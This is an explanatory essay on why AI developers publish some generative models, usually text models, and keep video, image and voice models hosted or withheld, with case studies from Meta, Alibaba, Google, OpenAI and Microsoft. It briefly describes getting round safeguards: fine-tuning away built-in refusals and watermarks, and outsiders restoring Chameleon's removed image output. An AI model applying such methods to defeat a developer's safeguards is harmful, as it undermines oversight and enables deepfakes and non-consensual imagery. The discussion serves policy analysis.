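# Why AI developers hold back some kinds of generative model, such as video generators, and release others

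## How generative models are released, and how text, image and video models differ

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or video after training on a very large number of examples. The kind of content a model takes in or produces is called its modality. Developers decide who may use a finished model and how, and they have often decided differently for different modalities. For example, a company might let anyone download its text model but keep its video model private. This choice depends partly on how the two kinds of model work and partly on what a developer gives up by releasing a model.

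### Text models and diffusion models

A text model, or language model, writes by predicting the next word, adding it to the text and predicting again from the longer text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of GPT-2, reports that OpenAI trained the model on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, solely to predict each word from all the words before it.

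Training adjusts a huge set of numbers inside the program, called weights or parameters, until its predictions improve. The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model or change it, most often by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new data. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and could then have it write a review to match a chosen star rating.

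Most image and video generators use another method, diffusion. During training, developers mix random noise into a real picture and have the model predict the clean picture from the noisy one, with a caption as a guide. If *z* stands for the picture in numerical form and *ε* for random noise, one common mixture is

√(1 − *s*²) · *z* + *s* · *ε*

where *s* runs from 0 (the picture untouched) to 1 (nothing but noise). The research group Kandinsky Lab, in *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026), uses this mixture with *s* = 0.7 in the stage of its video generator that sharpens a finished clip, so that the model there starts from a roughly equal blend of low-resolution video and noise. To make a picture from a text prompt alone, a diffusion model starts from pure noise, which looks like television static, and removes some of it at each of many steps until a picture remains.

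OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), the technical report on the video generator Sora, explains how diffusion can be used for video. One network compresses the video, and the program then cuts the compressed video into patches, small blocks that each cover part of the frame for a short time. Patches play the same role as tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. The diffusion model learns to turn noisy patches into clean ones, and a decoder turns the clean patches back into pixels. An image is a video with one frame, so the same model can make both.

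The two methods also overlap. Dieleman, a speaker at a 2026 AI Engineer conference, explained that piece-by-piece prediction can generate images and video too, although diffusion generally gives better pictures and sound for a model of the same size. MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds* describes CausVid, a system that combines the two methods by using a diffusion model that handles a whole clip at once to train a second model to predict the next frame quickly. The generation method alone is therefore a weak reason for releasing text and video models on different terms. The larger differences are in what a video model produces and what a user can put into it.

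### What video adds

The most obvious difference between image and video models is that a video model must generate many frames. A five-second clip from Kandinsky 6.0 Video has 121 of them, at 24 frames per second, and they have to be consistent with each other. A face, for example, must stay the same face when the head turns. The survey *Bridging Text and Video Generation* (2025) lists this consistency over time among the field's inherent problems. In early 2024, OpenAI said that Sora often, but not always, preserved people and objects after they left the frame, and that it got the physics of breaking glass wrong.

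Many of these systems gained sound later. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* generates speech, music and noises along with the picture, and matches lip movements to the words. Its larger version has 29 billion parameters: 19 billion for the picture, 5 billion for the sound and 5 billion for the links that let each influence the other. Kandinsky Lab first trained the sound part on 40 million audio tracks, then trained both parts together on 7 million clips whose picture and sound matched.

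The ability to upload a photograph probably adds most to the risk of harm. Many video generators accept a still image as the first frame and animate it. If the image shows a real person, the user can make that person's likeness, meaning a recognisable face, body or voice, do things the person never did. The gravest common abuse is non-consensual intimate imagery, which means sexual pictures or video of a real person that someone makes or shares without consent. A text model can write lies about a named person but cannot depict that person. Image generators share the problem with video generators, and a still image can do much of the same damage.

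Motion also makes output harder to check. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) reports that the company's child-safety filters examined two frames per second of video. Checking frames separately can miss a temporal risk, which is a harm that appears only when the frames are seen in sequence.

### Six levels of access

People often describe models as open or closed. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) replaced those two categories with six levels. Irene Solaiman had worked on the release of GPT-2 at OpenAI and was by then at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still uses her scheme as the starting point for its account of release. The table gives an example for each level, based on how its developer first released it.

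| Level | Example | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Gopher, a language model from DeepMind | Everything, including whether outsiders know that the model exists |
| Gradual or staged | GPT-2 | The timing of each further step, but not the parts already published |
| Hosted | Midjourney, an image generator on a website and the chat service Discord | Who has an account, what they can enter and what they get back |
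| Cloud or API (a channel through which other people's software sends requests) | GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2 | The same, and also how many requests each user makes and whether users may fine-tune |
| Downloadable | OPT-175B, a language model from Meta | Which parts to publish, who may download them from the source, and the terms of the licence |
| Fully open | BLOOM, a language model from the research community BigScience | The terms of the licence |

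At the hosted and API levels, a developer can also choose between opening the service to everybody and gating it, admitting only selected users. Gating works less well for downloads, since a person who has the files can pass them on. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its hosted launch, before their planned release. Licences are also weak, because the developer cannot see most of what people do with a model on their own machines.

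Seger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that "open source", in ordinary talk about AI, covers both of the last two levels. A fully open release includes the training data and code. An open-weight release only has to include the weights, but these matter most for most questions about misuse because they are enough to run and alter the model.

Publishing a model doesn't guarantee that people can use it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model published by Meta, needed at least eight specialised processors, costing about $200,000. The larger of the Kandinsky video models, however, runs on a gaming graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, in a computer with roughly 60 gigabytes of ordinary memory. Its faster version takes about 12 minutes on one such card to make a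 five-second clip at standard resolution. Small text models also run on personal computers, so this comparison somewhat overstates how accessible video models are relative to text models. Still, the cost of hardware does not necessarily prevent private individuals from using published video models.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

The release of generative models became a public controversy with GPT-2, a text model. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company declined to publish the full model, training data or training code. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI linked these fears to earlier work on fake images, audio and video. It called its decision an experiment and said it might be wrong.

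The decision was unusual at the time. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported within a day that academic researchers had been mostly hostile. Many of them thought the model was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking press attention.

OpenAI then widened access in steps, leaving time between them to study the effects, and called this a staged release. It published a version with 124 million parameters in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). During this period, four outside institutions studied the models under agreements with the company.

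Some findings favoured release. Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and OpenAI reported scores of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the largest version. Other findings weighed against release. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company thought too low for use without other checks.

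OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse over the nine months, but that result deserves some caution. The company monitored public forums, where it found people who discussed misuse but showed little skill. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that states and organised criminals would be much harder to observe. The largest model was also not public for most of the period.

OpenAI's staged release could limit access to GPT-2's capabilities only until outsiders built their own versions. Students in Munich and at Brown University independently reproduced the model, and the Brown group published its version. Such cases are why people debating release often discuss marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow. OpenAI had used this reasoning in May, when it justified the second step of its staged release partly on the ground that many others could already train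 a model that strong.

### Why a hosted model can change and published weights cannot

A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, which process every request. The developer can therefore replace the model's weights overnight, add a filter, close an account or switch the service off. Meta withdrew the public demo of its language model Galactica within three days, after users showed that it produced disinformation.

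The same arrangement lets a developer add safeguards to the model. Before it launched Sora, OpenAI had people in nine countries try to make the system produce forbidden material, which is called red-teaming. It also used classifiers, which are models that sort content, to block forbidden requests and outputs. It added provenance marks to the videos, which are watermarks or signed metadata showing that a file came from AI. OpenAI described these measures in a system card, a developer's published account of a model's risks, tests and safeguards.

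When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people run the model on their own machines and their requests never reach the developer. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe the consequences in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The developer cannot see abuse, trace it or withdraw the release. It can publish a corrected version, but this helps only where users install it. Users can skip the watermarking step and remove built-in refusals by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmless data for an ordinary purpose can also weaken refusals by accident.

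A company that starts with a hosted service can publish the weights later, but it cannot recall weights it has already published. This gives a developer who is unsure of the dangers a reason to begin closed, in any modality. It does not establish how long the developer should wait, and waiting delays the benefits that Tse and colleagues also attribute to open weights, including independent scrutiny, cheaper research and private use on local machines.

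### The record from 2018 to 2022

Solaiman also plotted the original release method of prominent generative systems over five years. Open release was common until the staged release of GPT-2. After 2021, the number of new systems and the number of closed ones both rose sharply. Large companies moved towards closed release across text, images and other modalities. Google and DeepMind, both part of Alphabet, accounted for most of the fully closed systems, including Google's image generator Imagen, while OpenAI tended to offer restricted access. The most open systems came mainly from smaller groups founded on openness, such as EleutherAI and BigScience. Meta's OPT-175B was an exception among the large companies' systems.

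Language models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly towards the open end, while more powerful ones, especially those from large companies, mostly were not. Solaiman thought caution about risk might explain this, but also noted that many large companies could now build such models and keep them closed. Her charts do not separate the two explanations.

They also don't show that companies treated equally powerful text and video models differently. There was no standard way to compare capability across modalities, so she gave every system the same weight. A closed video generator and a downloadable text model might differ in capability as well as modality. She also said her list was incomplete, and it left out models fine-tuned from earlier ones.

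Release practices have since changed. By November 2026, Tse and colleagues were reporting that open-weight releases near the frontier of capability were accelerating. Their co-authors included staff of Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes large models. Video models were also being released both ways. Google's Veo was available only as a service, while Kandinsky 6.0 Video was free to download.

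### Four views of the pattern

Some people think a developer should withhold a video model until it understands what the model can do and whom it can hurt. Others would let the public use it through a hosted service, where filters, testing and provenance marks reduce the harm and the developer can still correct its mistakes. Supporters of open weights would publish video models as well as text models, so that outsiders can study and adapt them. They doubt that holding one model back achieves much when similar ones are already available. Sceptics of all these arguments think that computing costs, copyright and the fear of lawsuits explain more of what companies do than safety does.

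## Companies that opened one kind of model and kept another closed

One way to test these views is to compare models from the same company, because the companies combined in Solaiman's charts had very different attitudes to openness. If one company publishes its text model and withholds its video model, the reason is probably a difference between the models. That difference need not be safety, because the video model may also be newer, cost more to run or compare better with its rivals.

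The table lists the main cases from Meta, Alibaba, Google and OpenAI. The third column shows what users could generate with each model, which was sometimes less than the model could produce. A dash means coverage of the release gives no reason.

| Developer | Model | Output offered | Date | Access | Reason stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Make-A-Video | None (makes video) | September 2022 | Research paper only | More testing before a safe release |
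| Meta | LLaMA | Text | February 2023 | Weights, for non-commercial research | Commitment to open AI |
| Meta | Voicebox | None (makes speech) | June 2023 | Model and code withheld | Risk of misuse |
| Meta | Chameleon | Text, with images withheld | June 2024 | Weights, for research | Remaining risks |
| Meta | Movie Gen | None (makes video and sound) | October 2024 | Research paper and two test sets | Risks weighed model by model, no details |
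| Meta | Muse Spark | Text | April 2026 | Hosted | – |
| Meta | Muse Image | Images | July 2026 | Hosted | – |
| Meta | Muse Video | None (makes video and sound) | July 2026 | Preview of sample clips | Gaps in performance |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open | Text | October 2026 | Weights | Access for everyone; safety thresholds met |
| Alibaba | Wan 2.1 and 2.2 | Video | February and July 2025 | Weights | – |
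| Alibaba | Wan 2.5, 2.6, 2.7 and 3.0 | Video | September 2025 to August 2026 | Hosted | – |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5 | Text | February 2026 | Weights, with a hosted version alongside | – |
| Google | Gemma | Text | From 2024 | Weights | – |
| Google | Veo | Video | From 2024 | Hosted | – |
| Google | Gemini Omni Flash | Video, with speech editing withheld | May 2026 | Hosted | Continuing tests and safety evaluation |
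| OpenAI | GPT-4o | Text first, images from March 2025 | May 2024 | Hosted | Work on infrastructure, usability and safety |

### Meta's separate text, speech and video models

Meta has the longest record of treating kinds of model differently. In 2022 it made its language model OPT-175B downloadable. That September it announced Make-A-Video, which turns a line of text into a short clip, but it did not publish the model. It shared a research paper, which it described as part of its commitment to open science, and said it planned to release a demo (Meta, 2022). On the project's website, *Make-A-Video*, Meta said it hoped to open the technology to the public eventually but would keep testing it to make each step of release "safe and intentional". It had already filtered the training data and put a watermark on every clip. It set no release date and did not specify a test the system would have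 to pass first.

In February 2023 Meta released the LLaMA language models under a non-commercial research licence. It announced Voicebox, a speech generator, on 16 June (gHacks, *Meta Voicebox is ready, but not available to use*). The Stack reported that Voicebox could produce authentic-sounding speech from a two-second recording, and that Meta withheld both the model and its code despite Mark Zuckerberg's commitment to open-source AI. Meta gave the risk of misuse as its reason. The Independent noted that the company named no specific harms, although other people had warned about scam calls and fake news videos that used copied voices. The two decisions were only four months apart, so a general change of policy is an unlikely explanation. But people can also misuse text models for fraud, and Meta did not explain in its statement why the risk was acceptable for LLaMA but not for Voicebox.

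Meta held back only some of its audio models. In June 2024 it promised to publish the weights of JASCO, which generates music from text, chords and beats, under a non-commercial licence (Meta, 2024). It also released AudioSeal, a tool for marking and detecting AI-generated speech. These choices suggest that Meta worried more about imitation of real people's voices than about audio in general.

In October 2024, the Movie Gen team at Meta published *Movie Gen*, which described a video model with 30 billion parameters and an audio model with 13 billion. The video model could make clips of up to 16 seconds, and a further-trained version could put a person from an uploaded photograph into a new scene. The team explained its training methods in detail and published two sets of test prompts for other researchers, but it did not publish the weights.

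The video model used the same basic architecture as Llama 3, a family of text models whose weights Meta had published, and was much smaller than the 405-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta let people download. Size and unfamiliar design are therefore poor explanations for why Meta released the Llama weights but not the video model's. Running costs might have discouraged Meta from offering a free public service, but if it had published the weights, the people who downloaded them would have paid those costs.

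Meta cited risk as its reason for keeping Movie Gen closed, but the model's quality may also have played a part. The Movie Gen team reported that the model made better videos overall than commercial systems from Runway, Luma Labs and OpenAI, so Meta would have been giving away something that its rivals sold. According to Reuters' *Meta, challenging OpenAI, announces new AI model that can generate video* (2024), Meta's spokespeople said the company was unlikely to open Movie Gen to developers as it had opened Llama, because it "considers the risks individually for each model". They declined to give the assessment for Movie Gen, so outsiders could not check the safety reason. They also said that Meta was working with entertainment companies and planned to put the model into its own products the following year. The model seemed unfinished, however, as Capacity reported that Chris Cox, the chief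 product officer, did not expect it to be ready as a product "anytime soon".

### Chameleon and the removal of image output

Chameleon is a better comparison because Meta trained a single model to take in text and images and produce any mixture of the two. On 18 June 2024, the company released versions with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters that accepted text and images but produced only text. Meta said it had trained these versions for safety, but that risks remained and it was not releasing the image generator "at this time". It hoped researchers would use the released models to develop ways to detect and reduce harm.

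Date and training cost cannot explain this difference, since the same training produced both the text and image outputs. Meta's concern about risk is a more plausible explanation here than for Movie Gen. But images can raise different legal problems from text, and the image output may have been less finished.

Chameleon generates images without diffusion, as Chern, Su and colleagues (2024) explain in *ANOLE*. A separate network divides an image into small pieces and replaces each piece with the closest match in a fixed list of visual patterns. Each pattern's number in the list becomes a token. The model predicts these image tokens the same way it predicts text tokens, and a decoder turns them back into pixels. A developer can switch off image output by preventing the model from choosing image tokens or by leaving out the decoder. Meta did not describe its method in its announcement.

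Image output that has been removed from published weights is easy to restore, because the model still needs most of what it has learned about images to understand the pictures users give it. About three weeks after the release, Chern and colleagues at the Generative AI Research Lab published a version of the smaller Chameleon that could make images again. They retrained a small part of the model on about 6,000 pictures, which took around half an hour on eight specialised processors. They warned that they had not trained the restored image output to be safe.

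Their evidence was sample pictures, with no measured comparison against the version Meta had kept. It shows that outsiders could restore image output, but not that they recovered its original quality. The restored model was still good enough for a later project, described in *Thinking with Generated Images* (2025), to use as its base for reasoning in both words and pictures.

OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024 as a model that could produce text, speech and images, but initially offered only text output. ChatGPT users received its image output in March 2025. At launch, OpenAI had said that the remaining outputs needed work on infrastructure, usability and safety, so safety was only one of its reasons for the delay. Users could do little to shorten the delay. A prompt may get past a refusal, but it cannot add an output that a hosted service does not provide. Restoring Chameleon's image output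 required the model's weights, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4o's.

### Meta closed its text models in 2026, then opened some again

For part of 2026, Meta's newest text models were closed too. In April it launched the closed model Muse Spark, which accepted text, images and speech but produced only text. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the launch as a move away from Meta's open-weight strategy. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg promised new open models in the same family. A special concern about images or video cannot explain why Meta kept this text model closed.

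Meta soon treated image and video models differently again. In *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (7 July 2026), it made its new image generator available in some of its apps and showed sample clips from its new video generator. Meta said that Muse Video was coming soon, and that it was still working on matching sound to picture and making fast motion physically accurate. It did not give safety as a reason for the wait, although it planned to extend its invisible watermark from images to video. By August, Meta was also offering Muse Image to outside programmers through a hosted interface.

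That same month the company published the weights of a text model, Muse Glimmer. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reports that it had 30 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer with a single consumer graphics card. Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets people change a model and use it commercially. On 15 October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the weights of a far larger model, with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. The company said it wanted everyone to have access to the best models. It had given this one extra safety training and found that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's framework for the most severe risks.

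Meta published Muse Spark Open, which can examine video, but has kept Muse Video's weights private. In one of Meta's tests, Muse Spark Open reviewed footage frame by frame and used editing software to select and crop the strongest moments. As with Chameleon, Meta released a model that could take in pictures and withheld one that could make them. In both cases the company separated visual input from visual output, so describing it as open with text and closed with video is inaccurate.

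### Alibaba closed its main video models first

Alibaba, by contrast, started with open models in both modalities. It published the weights of Wan 2.1, a family of video generators, in February 2025 and those of Wan 2.2 on 28 July, both under the Apache 2.0 license. It also sold hosted access to the larger Wan 2.2 models. *Mixture of Video Experts* gives the prices as $0.02 per second of low-resolution video and $0.10 per second of high-definition video. The release was open-weight rather than fully open. The European Open Source AI Index, which records what developers disclose, found no explicit description of the training data.

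Then Alibaba stopped releasing the weights of its main video models. Atlas Cloud (2026) checked the official pages on 20 August 2026 and found 33 public repositories, none with a version number above 2.2. Wan 2.5, 2.6, 2.7 and 3.0 had all come out without weights, with 3.0 released as a hosted test version on 6 August. Atlas Cloud has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells access to video models, but anyone can repeat its count.

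Concern about misuse does not explain the timing well. Alibaba published Wan 2.2 five months after 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine* reported on the abuse of Wan 2.1, though the company may have become more worried later.

Alibaba's text models stayed open longer. In February 2026, after it had moved its main video line to hosted access, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.5, a large language model. According to Willison, a programmer who writes about new models, the hosted version that Alibaba sold alongside it could handle about 1 million tokens at once, compared with 256,000 for the published model, and came with web search and a tool for running code. Alibaba could therefore give away the weights and still sell a more convenient product.

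By about April, the newsletter AI Central was describing a "coordinated pivot" across Alibaba's language, image and video models. The original Qwen-Image had been open, but Alibaba's newest image and multimodal models were not. The timing was less coordinated than that phrase suggests, because Wan 2.5 had been closed since September 2025, but the text and video lines both became less open. The dangers of video alone would not explain new restrictions on text, so this favours a commercial explanation, although Alibaba may have had different reasons for each line.

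Alibaba kept newer models in its main Wan series closed despite demand for open video models. AI Central put downloads of Wan 2.1 and 2.2 at more than 30 million, and over 100 developers had supported a public request for information about the weights of Wan 2.5. AI Productivity, an undated and less reliable source, reports that Alibaba promised to keep opening new versions of both Qwen and Wan, but the company had not done so for the main Wan series by August 2026.

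Alibaba held back its most valuable general video models but continued to publish some specialised models. *Wan 3.0 Ecosystem Signals* (2026) notes that in July the company released the weights of Wan-Dancer, which generates dance from music, under Apache 2.0. Alibaba also published a technical report on its music generator, WanSong.

### Google's open text models and restricted video features

Google publishes the weights of its Gemma text models and offers its Veo video generators as a service. It was more restrictive in 2022, when it withheld both its image generator, Imagen, and its video generator, Imagen Video. Google also keeps its strongest text models, the Gemini series, closed. Gemma gives the public a smaller alternative to Gemini, but Veo has had no open counterpart. The difference between how Google releases Gemma and Veo may therefore reflect which products it can share without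 hurting its business, as well as how it judges text and video models.

Google made a finer choice within one model, releasing Gemini Omni but withholding its ability to edit speech. The company introduced the model in May 2026 as a system that could "create anything from any input — starting with video", according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini Omni can generate 'anything from any input,' starting with video*. The first version, Omni Flash, accepted text, images, sound and video and was soon available in Google's apps. eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts* reported that Google was still testing speech editing and evaluating its safety.

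Accounts differ on whether Google held back the avatar feature, which lets people put a digital version of themselves into videos. The Next Web described it as held back in the headline of *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026). eWeek reported that people could use it after recording themselves reading a series of numbers, a step meant to address fears of deepfakes. Google later listed avatars among the features of Omni 1.1 Flash, which replaced Veo 3.1 in the Gemini app for paying adults. The app can also turn up to five photographs into a video, and an identity check on avatars does not by itself cover photographs of other people.

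The model's available outputs also depend on where people use it. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview*, the developer version produces text and video, accepts images but does not produce them, and does not support audio. But the Gemini app's page for version 1.1 lists sound generation.

A company may leave out a type of output for reasons other than safety. Anyone who can generate a video can save one frame as a picture, so turning off image output but not video would prevent little harm. Google already offers a separate image generator, Nano Banana, and may want people to use that. Withholding speech editing is easier to connect with safety, because Google gave that reason and changing someone's words in a real recording is an obvious way to deceive people.

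### Developers that publish video models and have no open text model

Some smaller companies appear to reverse the usual pattern, with an open video model and no open text model. Genmo published the weights of its video generator Mochi 1 in October 2024, and Lightricks published those of LTX-Video the following month. These releases show that making video models does not in itself lead developers to keep their weights private. They are little evidence of how developers compare the risks of video and text, because both companies specialise in visual media and had no major language model to withhold.

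None of the four companies in the table has published a video generator while keeping all its text models closed, which would be a stronger counter-example. Alibaba came closest to treating the two kinds of model equally in 2025, when it published leading models of both.

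## The case for withholding a video model until its dangers are understood

Companies that withhold a model often explain the decision in a sentence or two, as Meta did with Movie Gen. Google's researchers gave much fuller reasons in 2022, when they announced but did not release the image generator Imagen and the video generators Imagen Video and Phenaki. All three teams wanted to reduce the dangers before releasing a model, but most of the dangers they described were not specific to video.

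### Google's refusals in 2022

Google Research's still-image model, Imagen, came first, and the team released neither its code nor a public demo. On the project's website, the team explained that people might misuse the model and that its training data was a problem. The team had filtered part of that data, but it had also used LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images that includes pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. In small internal tests, Imagen tended to show people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes.

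The team added that researchers had done comparatively little work on measuring social bias in image generators, and it considered established measures essential to responsible release. This is the closest Google came in 2022 to treating a lack of knowledge about a model's risks as a reason to delay its release, though the model made still images rather than video.

In *Imagen Video*, Ho, Chan and colleagues warned that people might use their model, which produced 5.3-second high-definition clips, to generate fake, hateful, explicit or harmful content. In internal trials they filtered both the prompts and the finished videos, and their tests suggested that filters could catch much of the explicit and violent material. But the model and its text encoder, which converts a prompt into numbers, had been trained on problematic data, and social biases and stereotypes remained that were hard to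 detect and filter. The team withheld the model and its source code "until these concerns are mitigated".

The Imagen Video paper names bias as a concern immediately before refusing to release the model, but bias also affects text and image models. The three papers it cites on problematic data are about language models and collections of captioned images. Imagen Video's text encoder came from T5, a language model whose weights Google had already published. Bias alone is therefore a poor explanation for publishing a text model and withholding a video model.

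Phenaki's researchers gave a reason that fits video better. They warned that people could use a system like theirs, which could animate an ordinary phone photograph, to make videos of someone without that person's knowledge or consent. They did not think their model's output was generally indistinguishable from real footage, but thought selected clips might already be.

They too had trained on LAION-400M, which improved their results, and were already training a new version on cleaner data. They withheld the model, code, data and demo while they worked on filters and on measuring bias.

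### Talking faces and copied voices

In 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI each withheld a system mainly because people could use it to impersonate others. Microsoft withheld VASA-1, which turns one photograph and a speech recording into a video of the person talking. Xu, Chen and colleagues reported in *VASA-1* (2024) that it ran on a desktop computer with a single gaming graphics card and started producing video after 0.17 seconds, fast enough for a live call.

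Microsoft's researchers acknowledged that VASA-1 could be used for impersonation but pointed out that its videos still had visible flaws. On a measure of distance from real footage, where lower is better, VASA-1 scored 106, compared with 210 for the best of three earlier systems and 29 for real video. These flaws offer only temporary protection, since VASA-1 had already roughly halved the best earlier score. Microsoft said it had no plans to release a demo, a programming interface, a product or further technical details, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft teases easy video deepfake tool, declines to release it*.

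Microsoft appears to have later released the technology for a restricted use. In September 2025 it introduced Copilot Portraits, animated faces that talk with users of its Copilot assistant. Tech Edition's *Microsoft gives Copilot AI human-like faces for real-time chats* reports that the feature uses VASA-1, citing a post on Copilot's Discord server. Dataconomy's *Microsoft Copilot tests Portraits using VASA-1 AI* (2025) also reports that it uses VASA-1. Microsoft's own announcement, *Introducing a more immersive chat experience with Copilot Portraits*, does not name the technology.

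The feature was open to a limited number of adults in the United States, Britain and Canada. They could choose from 40 portraits that Microsoft had deliberately made unrealistic, so they could not use VASA-1's riskiest ability, animating a photograph of a real person. Microsoft continued to withhold that ability elsewhere. In 2025 Xu, Chen and colleagues presented VASA-3D, which makes a three-dimensional talking head from one photograph, only as a research demonstration.

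OpenAI's Voice Engine, developed in late 2022, could copy a voice from a 15-second sample. The company already used it for the preset voices in ChatGPT. In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), OpenAI chose to "preview but not widely release" voice copying and noted that the risks were especially pressing in an election year.

A small group of partners had access to Voice Engine, on condition that they obtained the original speaker's consent and told listeners that the voice was artificial. Their work also shows the kind of benefit that delaying a release can hold back. Doctors used the model and a video made for a school project to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech because of a brain tumour.

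OpenAI said that any wide release of such technology should include a check that the original speaker had knowingly supplied the voice, and a list of prominent people whose voices the service would refuse to imitate. It also wanted society to prepare, for example by having banks stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity.

OpenAI has since widened access to voice copying through a feature called Custom Voices, though still only for eligible customers (Salama, 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice*). By October 2026, it required those customers to upload a recording of the speaker reading a set consent phrase, along with a sample in the same voice. This closely matches the first safeguard, but the instructions for customers do not describe the second, a list of protected voices.

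Any customer of OpenAI's API could create a voice from a written description, but the company told customers not to ask for an imitation of a named person. Custom Voices offers the ability that OpenAI held back in 2024, though the company did not say in either document whether the product runs on Voice Engine.

### The argument from ignorance and irreversibility

Together, these concerns make a stronger argument than any of the teams made. A developer cannot recall weights once it has published them. If a video model turns out to be dangerous, many of the people it hurts will never have used it or agreed to the risk. Evidence of the harm may also arrive late, because a fake video of someone can circulate for months before they find out. A developer that publishes before it understands the dangers therefore takes an irreversible risk with other people's safety.

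Waiting keeps the choice open, and economists call the benefit of doing so option value. A simple model shows when this benefit is large enough to justify waiting. Let *p* be the probability that a release would prove seriously harmful, and *L* the net loss if it did. Let *c* be the benefit that people miss during the wait if the model is in fact harmless. If research during the wait settles whether the model is harmful, waiting is better when

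*p* · *L* > (1 − *p*) · *c*

Suppose a video model has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, the harm would be a loss of 50 units, and delaying a harmless model would lose 2 units of benefit. The expected loss is then 5 units from releasing the model now (10% of 50) and 1.8 units from waiting (90% of 2), so the developer should wait even though the model is probably harmless.

The decision model rests on the assumption that the developer learns something by waiting. A developer that learns nothing faces the same decision later and has lost the benefits of an earlier release. Ignorance of a video model's dangers is therefore a good reason to wait only if waiting is likely to reduce that ignorance.

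Irreversibility is a weaker reason to refuse hosted access, because a developer can end that access at any time. Google nevertheless also refused to offer public demos of Imagen and Phenaki. People who favour withholding can reply that closing a service does not remove the clips its users have already made, and that a sexual video of a real person may circulate for years. That harm is serious, but the developer can at least stop the service from producing more such videos.

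Harm to people who never used the tool is a stronger argument for withholding particular abilities than for withholding a whole model. Copilot Portraits animates faces but doesn't let users animate a photograph of someone else, and OpenAI offers invented voices more widely than copied ones. However, this approach depends on the developer keeping the model on its own servers. Outsiders restored Chameleon's image output within weeks of getting its weights, and they could try the same with an ability removed from a published video model. A developer that wants to publish weights may therefore have to assume that it is also releasing the model's most dangerous ability.

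Withholding a video model until its dangers are understood also limits what anyone can learn about them. Voice Engine's partners had agreed not to impersonate people without consent, so their tests could show the benefits and whether the rules were practical, but not much about what criminals would do. OpenAI had faced a similar problem with GPT-2, when it looked for misuse while the largest version was still private. In its statement on Imagen, Google Research recognised the value of outside audits and said it would look for a way to balance them against the risks of open access.

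Developers can still learn some things about a model without releasing it. Xu and colleagues trained a detector that told VASA-1's videos from real ones 97.8% of the time. In early work, they also found that VASA-1's videos could help train detectors to recognise a wider range of fakes. A company that does this research before release can give the public better defences when the model comes out.

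The detector would be less useful on a large video site than its accuracy suggests. Suppose one video in a thousand came from VASA-1 and the detector was wrong equally often about real and fake videos. Among a million videos, it would catch 978 of the 1,000 fakes but also flag about 22,000 real ones, so fewer than one in 20 flagged videos would be fake. Private research can improve a defence and still leave it inadequate, so the developer has to decide how much protection is enough.

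Another objection is that the argument applies to almost any new model. OpenAI gave similar reasons for withholding GPT-2, which produced only text. To justify treating video more strictly, a developer would have to show that it knows less about video models than about text models, or that video models could do more harm. Google did not make that comparison in its 2022 statements. The Phenaki paper came closest when it warned about videos of people who had not consented, but it did not compare that harm with the harm that text models do.

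### Whether Google met its own condition

Google's condition for releasing Imagen Video was also vague. Ho and colleagues did not say how much bias would be acceptable, which test would measure it or who would judge the result. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has solved the problem or changed its mind. OpenAI's conditions for voice copying were easier to check, since anyone with access can see whether the service asks for a consent recording.

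Google's 2022 concerns about Imagen Video also applied to Veo, which it began offering in 2024, because both models turned text into realistic video. Offering Veo did not technically break Google's word about Imagen Video, since Veo was a different model.

Google's later safety measures covered the main subjects of the 2022 statement, which were training data, explicit output and bias. The *Veo 2 Model Card* describes safety evaluations that took place before release and informed Google's decisions. For the next version, the *Veo 3 Tech Report* describes filters that removed risky material from the training data and a review of that data for fairness. Google also added an invisible watermark and filtered the model's output. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines* describes checks on business customers' prompts for violent, sexual, derogatory and toxic content.

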